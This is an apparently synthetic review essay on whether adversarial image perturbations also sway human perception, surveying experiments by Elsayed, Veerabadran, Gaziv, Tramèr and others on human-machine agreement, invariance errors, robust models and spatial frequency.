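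The researchers designed each perturbation to fool ten networks at once, because perturbations that fool many networks are more likely to fool another. They also gave each network a first layer that blurs the picture as the eye does away from the centre of gaze. Each pixel value could change by up to 32 levels, which was enough for people to notice but too little to change what they would call the picture if they had time.

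People made more errors on the perturbed pictures than on clean ones. But any visible pattern could cause more errors by degrading the picture, so the experiment included two controls.

The first control turned the perturbation upside down before adding it to the photograph. The flipped pattern has the same strength and nearly the same statistics, but it no longer lines up with the animal. On two networks not used to make the perturbations, the upright attacks succeeded 57% to 89% of the time, while the flipped ones changed fewer than 1.5% of answers. People also made more errors with the upright patterns, although the evidence was weaker for spiders and snakes. The average difference was small, probably 4 to 9 percentage points. In the cat and dog sessions, 22 of 35 people did worse with upright patterns than with flipped ones.

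Flipping the pattern does not fully rule out loss of image quality as an explanation. Elsayed and colleagues observed informally that their attacks often disrupt the edges of objects, so an upright pattern might hide a cat's outline while a flipped one falls partly on the background. In a later test with unlimited time, people still misclassified 13.5% of cats and dogs with upright patterns and 8.9% with flipped ones, which is some reason to take this possibility seriously.

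The second control deals with that objection better. Participants saw, for example, an aeroplane perturbed towards "dog", with "cat" and "dog" as the only buttons. Both answers are wrong, and hiding parts of an aeroplane gives no reason to prefer either. The experimenters perturbed as many pictures towards one answer as towards the other, so a general preference for "dog" would cancel out. In all three groups of categories, people chose the attack's target more than half the time, and the effect was statistically significant in each group, although the slower responses alone showed no significant bias. The perturbation budget was slightly larger here, at 40 levels. Still, this is good evidence that the perturbations pushed people, as well as networks, towards a particular answer.

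### Two levels out of 255

The 2018 experiment showed images for 63 milliseconds, a shorter time than most people spend looking at a photograph, and changed them by 32 levels, far more than most attacks need. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) removed both conditions in the new experiments of *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*. People saw two versions of the same photograph side by side for as long as they liked, with perturbations limited to 2, 4, 8 or 16 levels. The paper's first experiment is the 2018 one with the same data, so it does not count as a replication.

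Suppose people see two pictures of an omelette and are asked which looks more like a cat. The omelette is equally visible in both, so it can't guide their choice, and a weak influence from the perturbations may be detectable. Three experiments, each with nearly 400 people, used different pairs of pictures.

- In Experiment 2, both pictures showed a cat, for example. One perturbation raised the networks' score for "cat" and the other lowered it. The question is a natural one, but people might simply choose the sharper picture.
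- In Experiment 3, the photograph showed something else. One version had a perturbation towards "cat" and the other had the same perturbation flipped left to right. This is a stricter control than turning it upside down, because the left and right sides of a photograph tend to have more similar statistics than the top and bottom. The unflipped versions did look more distorted, but a further test indicated that people were not choosing by distortion.
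- In Experiment 4, one version was perturbed towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". Some blocks of trials asked which picture looked more like a cat, and others asked which looked more like a truck.

Experiment 4 is the most convincing because people's choices changed with the question. Someone who always chose the sharper or more distorted picture would choose the same one whichever question was asked, and would agree with the networks half the time. However, the question sounds absurd when both pictures show an omelette, and people may interpret it in different ways.

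People chose the picture that the networks favoured 3 to 5 percentage points more often than chance in Experiment 2, and 5 to 7 points more often in the other two experiments, averaged over the four budgets. The bias grew with the budget, but was reliable even at a budget of 2 levels. It appeared for all four categories or category pairs in each experiment.

Veerabadran and colleagues also compared how effectively perturbations from two types of network influence people. Convolutional networks apply the same small filters across a picture, while self-attention networks can directly relate distant parts of it. In a version of Experiment 4, people chose as predicted on 51.5% of trials with convolutional networks and 52.5% with self-attention networks, a difference that could be due to chance. But when a pair contained one picture of each type, people reliably favoured the self-attention picture.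 The self-attention perturbations contained more edges, and people tended slightly to prefer whichever picture in a pair had the stronger edges in its perturbation. The researchers conclude that people and networks are both sensitive to subtle statistical patterns in natural images, whatever the details of the network.

This conclusion applies to perturbations made to transfer. For Experiments 2 to 4, the researchers attacked six networks together and required the effect to survive rotation, rescaling and shifting. The panda's perturbation was made in one step against one network, so these results are weak evidence about how people would perceive it.

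Nobody seems to have published a direct replication of the two-level result. The large samples and the agreement among the experiments make a fluke unlikely, but the effect is so small that a test by an independent group would be useful.

### Why a bias of two points is not a new category

At 2 levels in Experiment 4, people chose the predicted picture on about 52% of trials, and a network that was not used to make the perturbations chose it on 85.3%. If the perturbation determined some choices and the rest were coin tosses, it would have determined about 4% of people's choices (4% plus half of the remaining 96% makes 52%) and about 71% of the network's.

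"Reliable" describes how sure we can be that the bias exists, not how strong it is. If the four budgets were equally common, each person judged 24 pairs at the 2-level budget and chose the predicted picture about 12.5 times, compared with 12 expected from guessing. That difference is too small to detect in one person, but 389 people judged some 9,300 such pairs, and with that many trials chance would typically move the result only half a percentage point from 50%. Inattention may have hidden part of the effect, but probably not much. If people had ignored the pictures on a quarter of the trials, they would still have chosen the predicted picture on only 52.7% of the others.

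Participants could choose which picture looked more like a cat even when neither looked like one, just as someone could say which of two grey cars was very slightly redder. According to Elsayed and Mozer, participants typically felt that their choice was arbitrary. When Veerabadran and colleagues asked people to classify single perturbed pictures, people made few errors even at 16 levels. Work cited by Reznik and colleagues shows that images made with robust models can affect people more strongly.

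Elsayed and Mozer describe the effect as brain activity that hints at a cat while the person sees a vase. That may be right, but "cat" is more specific than the experiments with small perturbations can support. Every pair in Experiment 4 combined an animal with a manufactured object (sheep and chair, dog and bottle, cat and truck, elephant and clock). A person who responded only to something soft or curved in the "cat" perturbation would have chosen correctly without any sense of a cat. Choosing between cat and dog would be a harder test. Elsayed and colleagues used that pair in 2018, but with visible perturbations. The safest reading of the results at 2 levels is that human vision registers something that the networks also use, which people may or may not accept as a sign of a cat.

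### Guessing what the machine answered

In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) gave participants more information. They told them that a machine had given surprising answers to some pictures, and asked them to guess which answer it had given. Most of the experiments used "fooling images", which are patterns made from scratch that a network confidently labels as an object, such as a round golden blob labeled "bagel". Other experiments used altered digits, photographs with a small altered patch in one corner, and computer models of objects with misleading surface textures.

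For most experiments, Zhou and Firestone reported the share of participants who agreed with the machine more often than chance. When participants had to pick from 48 labels, that share was 88%. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, objected that this measure makes weak agreement look strong. With 48 pictures and 48 labels, guessing gives one match on average. Zhou and Firestone counted everyone with two or more matches as agreeing with the machine, along with half of those with exactly one, so 45% of people guessing at random would count as agreeing. Dujmović and colleagues instead calculated the average share of pictures on which people chose the machine's label.

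| Pictures | Choice offered | Average agreement | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fooling images | Machine's label or a random one | 74.2% | 50% |
| Fooling images | Machine's first or second choice | 61.6% | 50% |
| Fooling images | 48 labels | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| Fooling images, with the question "What is this?" | 48 labels | 10.0% | 2.1% |
| Patterns like television static | 8 pictures for each label | 29.0% | 12.5% |
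| Altered digits | 9 digits | 16.0% | 11.1% |
| Photographs with an altered patch | 2 labels | 73.5% | 50% |
| Computer models of objects | 2 labels | 59.6% | 50% |

Every figure is above chance, so Zhou and Firestone were right that people can often guess better than at random. But people who agree with the machine on 10% of pictures still disagree with it on the other 90%, and none of the 335 people in the two experiments with 48 labels matched the machine on half the pictures. The digits, which most resemble an ordinary perturbation of a whole image, gave one of the weakest results.

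Dujmović and colleagues then tested whether people recognised the object or were eliminating poor options. In one fooling image, a network labels a bright orange curve "volcano" with over 99% confidence. Beside three randomly chosen labels, "volcano" may be the only one that suggests anything orange and curved. The researchers replaced the random labels with "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp", which fit the curve about as well. Over ten such pictures, people chose the network's label 49.8% of the time with random alternatives and 28.5% with competing ones. Guessing at random would give 25%.

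The choice of images mattered as much as the choice of labels. When the researchers kept the same machine labels but used other fooling images that least resembled the labelled objects, agreement between people and the machine fell below chance. When they made new static-like images with a standard method, agreement was at chance, and no single image did reliably better. People did no better on images that nearly all of ten networks labelled alike. In the test with competing labels, two networks agreed more than 90% of the time, while a network and a person agreed only about 10% of the time.

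The researchers chose the competing labels by eye to be tempting, which could seem unfair, but the network also had those labels among its thousand options and was still almost certain of its choice. The result does not show that the pictures look nothing like their labels, since people agreed with the network at nearly twice the chance rate when the alternatives were random. For example, an orange curve resembles both an erupting volcano and a lit lighter, in much the same respects.

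Zhou and Firestone would accept much of this. They doubt that their participants truly recognised most of the images. Like Buckner, they distinguish looking like something from looking to be that thing, a distinction participants could not express when they had to choose a label. The disagreement is mainly about what such partial resemblance implies. Zhou and Firestone take it as a sign that people and networks use some of the same features. Dujmović and colleagues think the two categorise objects in fundamentally different ways, since a few shared features are enough for the network but not for a person. Dujmović and colleagues' point matters more to the question of whether people see the intended category.

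Neither side claims that people can guess "gibbon" from the altered panda picture. Zhou and Firestone doubt that people could see a gibbon in it even if forced to choose. They attribute this to the limits of eyes and screens, which may hide the pattern before the brain can interpret it. This explanation is plausible for the panda, where the change was less than one level of pixel intensity, but it can't explain why people fail with the static-like images, which they can see clearly.

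### How sensitive a test should be

We can inspect a network's scores directly, but people often know more than they can report. Lepori and Firestone (2020) argue in *Can you hear me now?* that comparisons between people and machines often neglect this difference and so underestimate people. In their example, people who can't predict the path of a ball released from a swinging pendulum may still put a cup in the right place to catch it.

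Lepori and Firestone tested voice commands distorted so that software could recognize them but people reportedly heard noise. In an earlier study, no listener had correctly transcribed such a command. Lepori and Firestone played each distorted phrase forwards and backwards and asked which version contained English. Listeners chose correctly 70.6% of the time, against 50% for guessing. Given two options, they also picked the missing last word of a familiar phrase 67.6% of the time and the answer to a spoken sum 64.6% of the time. The sums are the most impressive result, because mishearing one word usually makes the answer wrong.

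These results are a good argument for tests like the paired pictures of Veerabadran and colleagues. But unlike a distorted command, which starts as an English sentence and so has a message to recover, an adversarial perturbation is computed from a network's gradients and may contain nothing that a person could recover, however sensitive the test.

A forced choice also records an answer from someone who recognizes nothing, and with ten labels that person is right 10% of the time by guessing. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) adds a "Cannot tell" button to its ten labels to separate recognition from lucky guesses. The button would work poorly for detecting a bias of two percentage points, because people who felt they were choosing arbitrarily might press it on every trial, but it would work better for finding out what category people believe they see.

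### Object parts that appear after averaging

A magnified perturbation usually looks like static to people, but it may contain a hidden pattern. *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (Menn, Feng and colleagues, 2023) proposes that each network's perturbation contains part of a recognisable shape, obscured by noise specific to that network. Averaging the perturbations from many networks should then cancel the noise and combine the parts of the shape.

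Suppose, as a rough illustration, that the part all the perturbations share is a tenth as strong as the noise in each. If the noise is independent, averaging 270 perturbations reduces it by a factor of √270, or about 16. The shared part is then about 1.6 times as strong as the remaining noise, so a shape that nobody could see in a single perturbation may become obvious in the average.

Menn and colleagues averaged 2,700 perturbations for each of 200 photographs from 20 categories. The perturbations came from untargeted attacks on 270 networks, using ten copies of the photograph per network, each with slightly different random noise. They then rescaled the averages to make them easier to see. For one of the attack methods, they asked people to match each average to one of the 20 categories. People chose the original photograph's category 80.7% of the time, while guessing would give 5%.

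People mostly recognised the object already in the photograph. The averaged perturbation for a tree frog shows a frog in negative, and adding it to the photograph weakens the contrast of the frog's features, which Menn and colleagues call the masking effect. Giant pandas were among the 20 categories, and by this account an averaged perturbation of a panda should show a panda in negative, not a gibbon. That fits the attack on the panda, which was untargeted and so did not aim for the gibbon label.

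Targeted attacks sometimes added features of the new category. An averaged perturbation targeting "cock" made a hen's crest larger and redder, and one targeting "tiger" made a Siamese cat's stripes more pronounced. The researchers picked these examples by eye and deliberately chose closely related categories. Networks can turn a car into a snake in many different ways, so changes between such distant categories tend to cancel out in the average.

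The parts of the perturbations that people can recognise also affect networks. At a strength of 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1 (about 5 out of 255), single-network perturbations lowered the average accuracy of four test networks from 81.8% to 63.3%, and averaged perturbations lowered it to 13.2%. When the researchers kept only the part of the averaged perturbation that lay on the object, accuracy fell to between 32% and 37%. Keeping only the background part, which covered a larger area, left accuracy above 60%.

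Menn and colleagues suggest that features like these partly explain why Ilyas and colleagues could train a classifier on pictures with wrong labels. This is doubtful for the fixed-target version of that experiment, where a classifier relying on the visible content would learn the wrong rule and Goh's robust features did worse than guessing.

A pattern that appears only after averaging was arguably present in the perturbations, since averaging can't create a frog that they did not share, but it may not count as one that people see. The viewers in this study saw it without the photograph, at greater contrast, and with the noise of hundreds of networks removed, and people looking at an attacked picture have none of these advantages. A test network given single-network perturbations chose the right category only about 5% of the time, no better than guessing, and the study did not show these perturbations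 to people.

We therefore learn more from averaging about what perturbations contain than about what people perceive in attacked pictures. A more direct test would be to add the averaged perturbation to a photograph, at the same five levels that fooled the networks, and ask people what the photograph shows.

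## Small changes that alter the category for people too

The perturbations that Veerabadran and colleagues made with standard models shifted people's choices by only a few percentage points. Perturbations of a similar size can make most people name a different animal if they are made with a robust model.

### Nine animals and a fifth of a second

Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, recruited 119 people online and showed them pictures for 200 milliseconds each. After each picture, they chose from nine categories: dog, cat, frog, turtle, bird, primate, fish, crab and insect. The researchers had perturbed most of the pictures using either a standard or a robust ResNet-50.

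Untargeted perturbations only moved the model away from the picture's true category. With the robust model and an ℓ2 budget of 30, about 90% of people's answers no longer named that category. Targeted perturbations moved the model toward one of the other eight categories, and people named the target 60% of the time, compared with about 11% for guessing. The 90% and 60% figures are corrected for careless answers. When targeted perturbations were applied to photographs from the internet and social media, people named the target 55% of the time.

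Perturbations from the standard model, within the same size limit, hardly disrupted people's answers and did not move them towards the target. Blending in a real photograph of the target category, up to the same limit, did not work either.

The untargeted results were much the same for viewing times between 100 and 800 milliseconds, so the short viewing time does not explain the effect. A forced choice doesn't measure how convincing the new animal looked, but a 60% share among nine options is far more than a faint bias in guessing would produce.

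Gaziv and colleagues call these short routes from one category to another "wormholes". They infer from the 60% that a picture often lies close to several other categories, but not always to all of them. They used only one type of network, which was most effective when adversarially trained with an ℓ2 budget of 3 and much less effective with a budget of 1.

If the model and most people both call the altered picture a frog, the picture is not an adversarial example in the usual sense, because people do not think the model's answer is wrong. Someone added the pattern on purpose, but people also see it as a sign of a frog.

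### What a size of 30 means

Gaziv and colleagues used colour pictures of 224 by 224 pixels, with each of the 150,528 values on a scale from 0 to 1. The largest possible ℓ2 distance between two such pictures is √150,528, or about 388, and two ImageNet photographs are typically about 130 apart. A perturbation of size 30, spread evenly, changes each value by 30/388, or about 20 levels out of 255. A perturbation of this size is small compared with the distance between photographs, but people can usually notice it. If the panda's ε referred to values between −1 and 1, its perturbation would have a size of about 1.4 on this scale.

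The experiments on standard models mostly used ℓ∞ limits, which have to be converted to ℓ2 sizes for comparison with this experiment. A 256 by 256 colour picture has 196,608 values, so changing each by 16 levels gives an ℓ2 size of (16/255) × √196,608, or about 27.8. The same change to a 224 by 224 picture has an ℓ2 size of about 24.3, because there are fewer values to add up. The fair comparison is therefore between 24.3 and 30, or between 16 levels and 20.

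These sizes are close, but their effects on people are very different. People made few errors on Veerabadran and colleagues' single pictures at 16 levels. People with unlimited time also named most of Elsayed and colleagues' cats and dogs correctly, although a perturbation of 32 levels could reach a size of 48.7 in a 224-by-224-pixel picture. The best evidence comes from the comparison by Gaziv and colleagues, who kept the budget, pictures and task the same and changed only the model used to make the perturbation.

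Size therefore does not separate noise from signal, partly because the ℓ2 norm does not depend on where the changes are. Suppose someone repaints 1% of a picture, changing each of those 1,505 values by half the full range. The change has a size of 0.5 × √1,505, or about 19.4, and the repainted patch could contain a whole small object. A change of the same size spread evenly over the entire picture would shift every value by about 13 levels.

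In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) replaced a goldfinch in an ImageNet picture with a pineapple using a change of ℓ2 size 19, and a hermit crab with a strawberry using a change of size 22. Random perturbations of the same sizes are imperceptible. Kumar (2018) gives an extreme case in *A general metric for identifying adversarial images*, turning a picture of a 6 into a 5 by changing a single pixel. The two pictures differ by less than 1% in the ℓ2 norm.

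### Human faces and monkey faces

Researchers can also find such changes without robust models. Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *Fooling the primate brain with minimal, targeted image manipulation*, altered human faces to look like monkey faces, and monkey faces and noise patterns to look like human faces. They tested the pictures on people and on neurons in two macaques. People saw each picture for 1.5 seconds and had unlimited time to answer.

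The monkeys only had to look at the screen, so the researchers inferred a category from the activity of neurons that respond strongly to faces. They trained a simple classifier on that activity until it could tell unaltered human and monkey faces apart about 98% of the time, then applied it to the altered pictures. The changes were about 14 to 28 levels per value, measured as the square root of the average squared change. A perturbation of size 30 in the study by Gaziv and colleagues is about 20 levels on this measure.

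At the strongest level, the best method made the neurons respond to 21% of altered human faces as if they were monkey faces. That method used a network trained to translate pictures from one category into another. Monkey faces were easier to change, and lining up a human face and blending it in worked on 69% of them. Attacks made for a group of 14 standard networks had essentially no effect on neurons or people, even at the strongest level.

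Blending worked here, although it failed for Gaziv and colleagues. Faces share a layout, so a blend of two faces still looks like a face. The strongest level also covered about half the distance from a typical human face to the nearest monkey face in the collection, while a size of 30 covers less than a quarter of the distance between typical ImageNet photographs.

Neurons' responses are weaker evidence than people's answers. When the researchers turned the translation network's changes upside down before adding them, the neurons still responded to 16% of the human faces as monkey faces, although people did not see monkey faces in those pictures. That rate was not significantly lower than the rate for the upright changes.

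### When the model should have changed its answer

When a small change alters the category people see, a model can also err by keeping its original output. For example, if someone turns a picture of a 3 into a 5 and the model still outputs "3", it has made an invariance error. Ordinary attacks cause the opposite error, in which the model's output changes even though the category people see does not.

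*Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2018) first described these errors for changes of any size. The researchers built a network that can run backwards because it turns a picture into an equally long list of numbers without losing information. The first 1,000 numbers are the scores for the ImageNet categories, and the classifier ignores the rest. The researchers combined the scores from one picture with the remaining numbers from another, then ran the network backwards. The result looked like the second picture, but the network gave it exactly the same 1,000 scores as the first.

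This network was about as accurate as a common ResNet-18, and a search found similar pictures for an ordinary ResNet-152. Jacobsen and colleagues blame the standard training loss, which does not push a model to use every feature of a category once a few of them predict the labels. In the story of the tanks, once a classifier can predict the labels by recognising sunny days, the loss does not push it to detect tanks.

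Tramèr and colleagues restrict the definition to small changes. Let f(x) be the model's answer for a picture x and O(x) the label people would give it. Starting from a picture that the model classifies correctly, they call x* an invariance adversarial example if

- f(x*) = f(x), so the model keeps its answer;
- O(x*) ≠ O(x), and people can still give x* a label;
- ‖x* − x‖ ≤ ε, so the change is within the budget.

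They then show that no single budget prevents both kinds of error if the measure of distance doesn't match human judgment. They define a distance as matching human judgment if every picture lies closer to all pictures of its own category than to any picture of another. The ℓ2 norm fails this test. In *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019) altered a photograph of a tennis ball in two ways. One change was nearly imperceptible and had an ℓ2 size of 24.3. The other removed the ball and left a strawberry, but had an ℓ2 size of only 23.2.

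A model that is robust to every change of up to 24.3 must still label the picture "tennis ball" after the ball has been removed. If robustness is required only for changes smaller than 23.2, adding the imperceptible pattern can still change the label. The example is imperfect because the picture contains two objects, as the researchers note, but the dilemma does not depend on that.

A distance that always agreed with people about which pictures are similar would solve the problem, but Tramèr and colleagues prove that building one is as hard as the classification task itself. With such a distance, someone could take one labelled example of each category and give any new picture the label of the nearest example, which would always match the label people would give.

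Ignoring part of the input can cause both kinds of error. In the task with two concentric spheres, Jacobsen and colleagues studied a classifier that ignored 10 of a point's 500 coordinates and was almost always right on random points. An attacker could move a point from the inner sphere to the outer one by changing only the ignored coordinates, and the classifier's output would stay the same. The attacker could also move a point along the outer sphere, so that more of its distance from the center came from the ignored coordinates, until the classifier wrongly placed it on the inner sphere.

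### Digits that people relabelled

Tramèr and colleagues tested the argument on the handwritten digits of MNIST, the only data set for which anyone had trained strongly robust models. For each test digit, a program searched the training set for a similar digit of another category, allowing small rotations, shifts and other adjustments. It then changed the test digit to resemble that one. One version limited how much each pixel's value, on a scale from 0 to 1, could change. Another tried to change as few pixels as possible (the number of changed pixels is called the ℓ0 norm). In one example, changing 20 of the 784 pixels turned a 3 into a 5.

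Forty people then labelled the results. The researchers counted a change as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a new digit.

| Change to the digit | Successful changes |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| Few pixels changed (about 25 in the successful cases) | 55% |
| Up to 0.3 per pixel, by program | 21% |
| Up to 0.4 per pixel, by program | 37% |
| Up to 0.4 per pixel, by hand | 88% |

The program missed many workable changes. One of the researchers edited 50 digits in a simple image editor, within the same limit of 0.4, and succeeded far more often than the program did (last row).

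Other researchers had proved that one model gives the test set's label for at least 87% of MNIST test digits, even after any change of up to 0.4. On the 100 digits that the program had altered within that limit, the model gave the original label 96% of the time. It matched the labels people gave these altered digits only 63% of the time, and the labels they gave the digits altered by hand 12% of the time. The proof is correct, but it covers only whether the model keeps the original label, not whether people would still choose that label.

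It is less certain that robust models do worse than ordinary ones. People relabelled only 21 digits after changes of up to 0.3. A standard ResNet-18 agreed with people on about seven of these (33%), and a model adversarially trained at that budget agreed on none. In the 2019 version of the study, Jacobsen and colleagues used a different standard network, which also agreed on none, so the gap between standard and robust models depends on the choice of standard network. Better evidence comes from a series of models that Tramèr and colleagues trained with increasing budgets. Models trained with larger budgets agreed with people less often about the altered digits.

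These limits are also very large for photographs, since 0.3 is about 77 levels out of 255. Tramèr and colleagues cite work suggesting that much smaller changes can matter in photographs. A change of 16 levels can make a cat look like a printed shower curtain, which is also an ImageNet category, and changes of 25 levels have reliably fooled people labelling CIFAR-10 pictures.

### Features that are too robust

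A model can ignore changes that matter to people and still score well on the test set. Tramèr and colleagues attribute this to features that predict the label and survive large perturbations but have little to do with the category. In MNIST, the number of bright pixels is a fairly good clue that a digit is an 8, though people don't define an 8 by how much ink it contains. An attacker with a budget of 0.4 cannot remove this clue.

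They also describe an artificial task with two categories. One feature, equal to +0.5 or −0.5, defines the category. A second feature, equal to +1 or −1, is almost unrelated to the category in the real world, agreeing with it perhaps 50.5% of the time. But the people who assemble a data set leave out unusual cases, so within the data set the two features might agree 99.5% of the time.

Suppose engineers now train a model to withstand changes of up to 0.99. An attacker can reverse the sign of the first feature but not the second, so the model learns to use the second feature and scores well under attack on the data set. But the model keeps the same prediction when someone reverses the first feature, even though this changes the true category.

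Such features are the counterpart of the non-robust features that Ilyas and colleagues found. They mislead the model but survive the attack, so a feature's robustness to perturbations doesn't show that people care about it. Engineers can weaken the link between these features and the labels by adding varied training pictures. When Tramèr and colleagues rotated and shifted the digits during training, the models agreed with people more often, but those trained with large perturbation budgets still did worse than the standard model.

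### How far apart the categories are

There is a serious objection to the idea that the usual budgets are too large. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured the ℓ∞ distance from each training picture to the nearest training picture with a different label. The table gives the smallest such distance in each collection, on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers set aside a few duplicate or very noisy pictures from two of the collections.

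| Collection | Usual budget | Smallest distance between categories |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 0.1 | 0.737 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 |
| SVHN, photographs of house numbers | 0.031 | 0.094 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 |

In CIFAR-10, any two pictures from different categories differ by at least 54 levels in some pixel value, and attackers are usually allowed to change each value by at most 8 levels. Yang and colleagues prove that a classifier can be both accurate and robust when categories are separated like this. Their classifier measures the distance from a picture to the nearest possible member of each category and chooses the closest category. If the categories are at least 2r apart and an attacker moves a picture by less than r, the picture is still less than r from its own category and more than r from every other, so the classifier's answer stays the same.

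This is a good reply to the claim that robustness must always reduce accuracy. Tsipras and colleagues proved that the two conflict in an artificial task whose categories overlap, but the categories in these picture collections do not overlap. Yang and colleagues attribute the loss of accuracy to current training methods, which produce models that do much better on training pictures than on new ones.

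However, the measurements don't rule out invariance errors, because they cover only distances between pictures in the collection. A photograph of a cat may be 54 levels from the nearest photograph of a dog in the collection but much closer to a picture that nobody has taken and that people would call a dog. For MNIST, where the separation is 0.737, the theorem implies that some classifier withstands changes of up to 0.368 to any digit in the collection. Yet Tramèr and colleagues got people to relabel 21 of 100 test digits with changes of at most 0.3, and that classifier would keep the old label for all 21.

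Yang and colleagues recognise a related limit. Their theorem covers all the pictures a category could contain, but they measured only those in existing data sets. They argue that close pairs must be rare, since none turned up in the test sets. That inference is reasonable for photographs people happen to take, but an attacker looks for the pictures that rarely occur.

The separation also reveals little about how a model could learn the right rule. *Adversarial Feature Alignment* (2024) points out that a picture can be far from every other category and still be closer to one of those categories than to the other pictures in its own. A classifier that copied the label of the nearest training picture would mislabel it.

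### Attacked pictures that no longer show their label

The standard test on CIFAR-10 allows changes of up to 8 levels, and some of those changes alter the category for people. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained a robust model that classified 93.68% of ordinary test pictures correctly, and 73.71% under AutoAttack. They then looked at the 2,629 of 10,000 attacked pictures that the model got wrong.

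Three members of the research team and GPT-4 classified each of these pictures, and the three people rated their confidence as high or low. The researchers called a picture valid if at least two of the four gave the original label, or if one person gave it with high confidence. By that rule, 727 pictures were invalid. For about 284 of these (39%), most of the people gave the same wrong answer as the model. Bartoldson and colleagues call these pictures "deceptive" because they seem to show an object from another category. The other invalid pictures show nothing clearly.

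Assuming people would name all of the remaining 7,371 pictures correctly, their average accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.46%. The researchers had separately predicted from hundreds of training runs that larger models and more data would raise accuracy under attack only to about 90%. They take the match as a sign that both figures reflect the same invalid pictures.

The match is suggestive, but the figure for people is rough. The three raters knew the purpose of the study. CIFAR-10 pictures are only 32 pixels wide, and some were hard to recognise even before the attack. The raters named about 64% of the 2,629 attacked pictures correctly. The paper describes this as 25% lower than their accuracy on the clean versions, which was therefore about 85% if the 25% is a proportion, or 89% if it means percentage points. Either way, they misnamed more than a tenth of the clean pictures.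 However, the attack targeted the model and not the raters, so a search aimed at people might have found more invalid pictures.

### A target of 100%

The highest reliable score on this test has not changed since that study. In an April 2026 copy of RobustBench, a public ranking of robust models, the model is still first, with 73.71%. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) gives a higher record of 75.28% for a modified version called MeanSparse. RobustBench also lists that score but ranks MeanSparse second, because a stronger attack reduced its score to 73.10%. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) also lists the original model first.

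Because of the invalid pictures, 100% is the wrong target. To reach it, a model must give every test picture its original label, however the picture is changed within 8 levels. It would have to give the 284 deceptive pictures a label that most of the raters rejected, and those pictures alone would be invariance errors on almost 3% of the test set. The ambiguous pictures may have no right answer, so counting the original label as correct measures only whether the model kept its answer.

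Still, 1,902 of the 2,629 pictures the model got wrong (72%) were valid. When Bartoldson and colleagues removed the invalid pictures from the test, the model's accuracy under attack rose only to 79.49%, while the estimate for people rose to 96.46%, leaving a gap of 17 points. They estimate that matching people on the original test by scale alone would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations in training, compared with somewhat more than 10²¹ for their best model.

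Removing invalid pictures is a sensible correction, but the list of 727 comes from attacks on one model. AutoAttack makes new pictures for every model it tests, and it may have to make larger visible changes to the objects when a model is more robust. People would then have to check the new pictures too. Preliminary results from the same study suggest that attacks during adversarial training also produce invalid pictures. Since adversarial training keeps the original labels, it would train the model to call some of those pictures "horse" when people no longer see a horse.

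## Whether fine detail can be treated as noise

The fineness of a perturbation might separate noise from signal, even though its size does not. The pattern added to the panda picture looks like static, which varies from one pixel to the next, while people seem to recognise a gibbon mainly by its shape. This suggests treating fine patterns as noise and large shapes as signal. If that rule were right, blurring a picture slightly would remove the attack and leave the animal recognisable.

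### Spatial frequency

Spatial frequency measures how many times brightness rises and falls across a picture. If a dark gibbon fills the middle of a photograph, with bright sky on either side, the brightness goes through about one cycle from left to right. If the gibbon's hairs are four pixels apart and the picture is 224 pixels wide, the fur has a frequency of 56 cycles per picture. The finest possible pattern alternates with every pixel, at 112 cycles.

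A Fourier transform rewrites a picture as a sum of waves of different frequencies. A low-pass filter removes the high frequencies, which blurs the picture. A high-pass filter removes the low ones, leaving little except thin lines and fine texture. The gibbon's general outline is low-frequency and its fur is high-frequency. But a sharp edge contains waves of every frequency, so a blur that removes the fur also softens the outline.

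### A cat with an elephant's skin

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) provides the best-known evidence that people and networks rely on different scales. The researchers made 1,280 pictures that each combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. People saw each picture for 300 milliseconds and chose one of 16 categories. Their instructions favoured neither shape nor texture.

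Among answers that matched one of the two objects, people went by shape 95.9% of the time and a standard ResNet-50 did so 22.1% of the time. Three other networks ranged from 17.2% to 42.9%. Training caused much of this difference. When Geirhos and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on photographs repainted in the styles of random paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the label, it went by shape 81% of the time.

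Texture is a useful feature in ordinary photographs. The same study tested a network that could only combine evidence from patches of 9 by 9 pixels. Its top five answers included the correct ImageNet category 70.0% of the time, compared with 92.9% for a normal ResNet-50. But texture isn't the same as high frequency, since the folds in an elephant's skin can be quite broad. These results therefore support the rule only loosely.

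### Accuracy from patterns that people barely see

In *High-frequency Component Helps Explain the Generalization of Convolutional Neural Networks*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2019) present eight CIFAR-10 pictures that a ResNet-18 labelled correctly from the high frequencies alone and incorrectly from the low frequencies alone. To a person, the low-frequency versions look almost identical to the originals. The researchers selected these eight pictures, so we can't tell from them how common such cases are.

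Wang and colleagues also trained networks on only the low or only the high frequencies of pictures, then tested them on ordinary pictures. Networks trained on low frequencies scored between 61.7% and 77.1%, depending on the cut-off. Those trained on high frequencies scored between 9.2% and 20.0%, where guessing would give 10%.

That result is weaker support for the rule than it seems, because the second group of networks had never seen a picture with its low frequencies intact. In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) filtered the test pictures in the same way as the training pictures. An ImageNet network then sorted pictures into 1,000 categories with more than 50% accuracy, using high frequencies that are nearly invisible to people. Fine detail in unaltered photographs therefore predicts their category. Yin and colleagues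 think these patterns are probably related to the useful features that Ilyas and colleagues found in perturbations.

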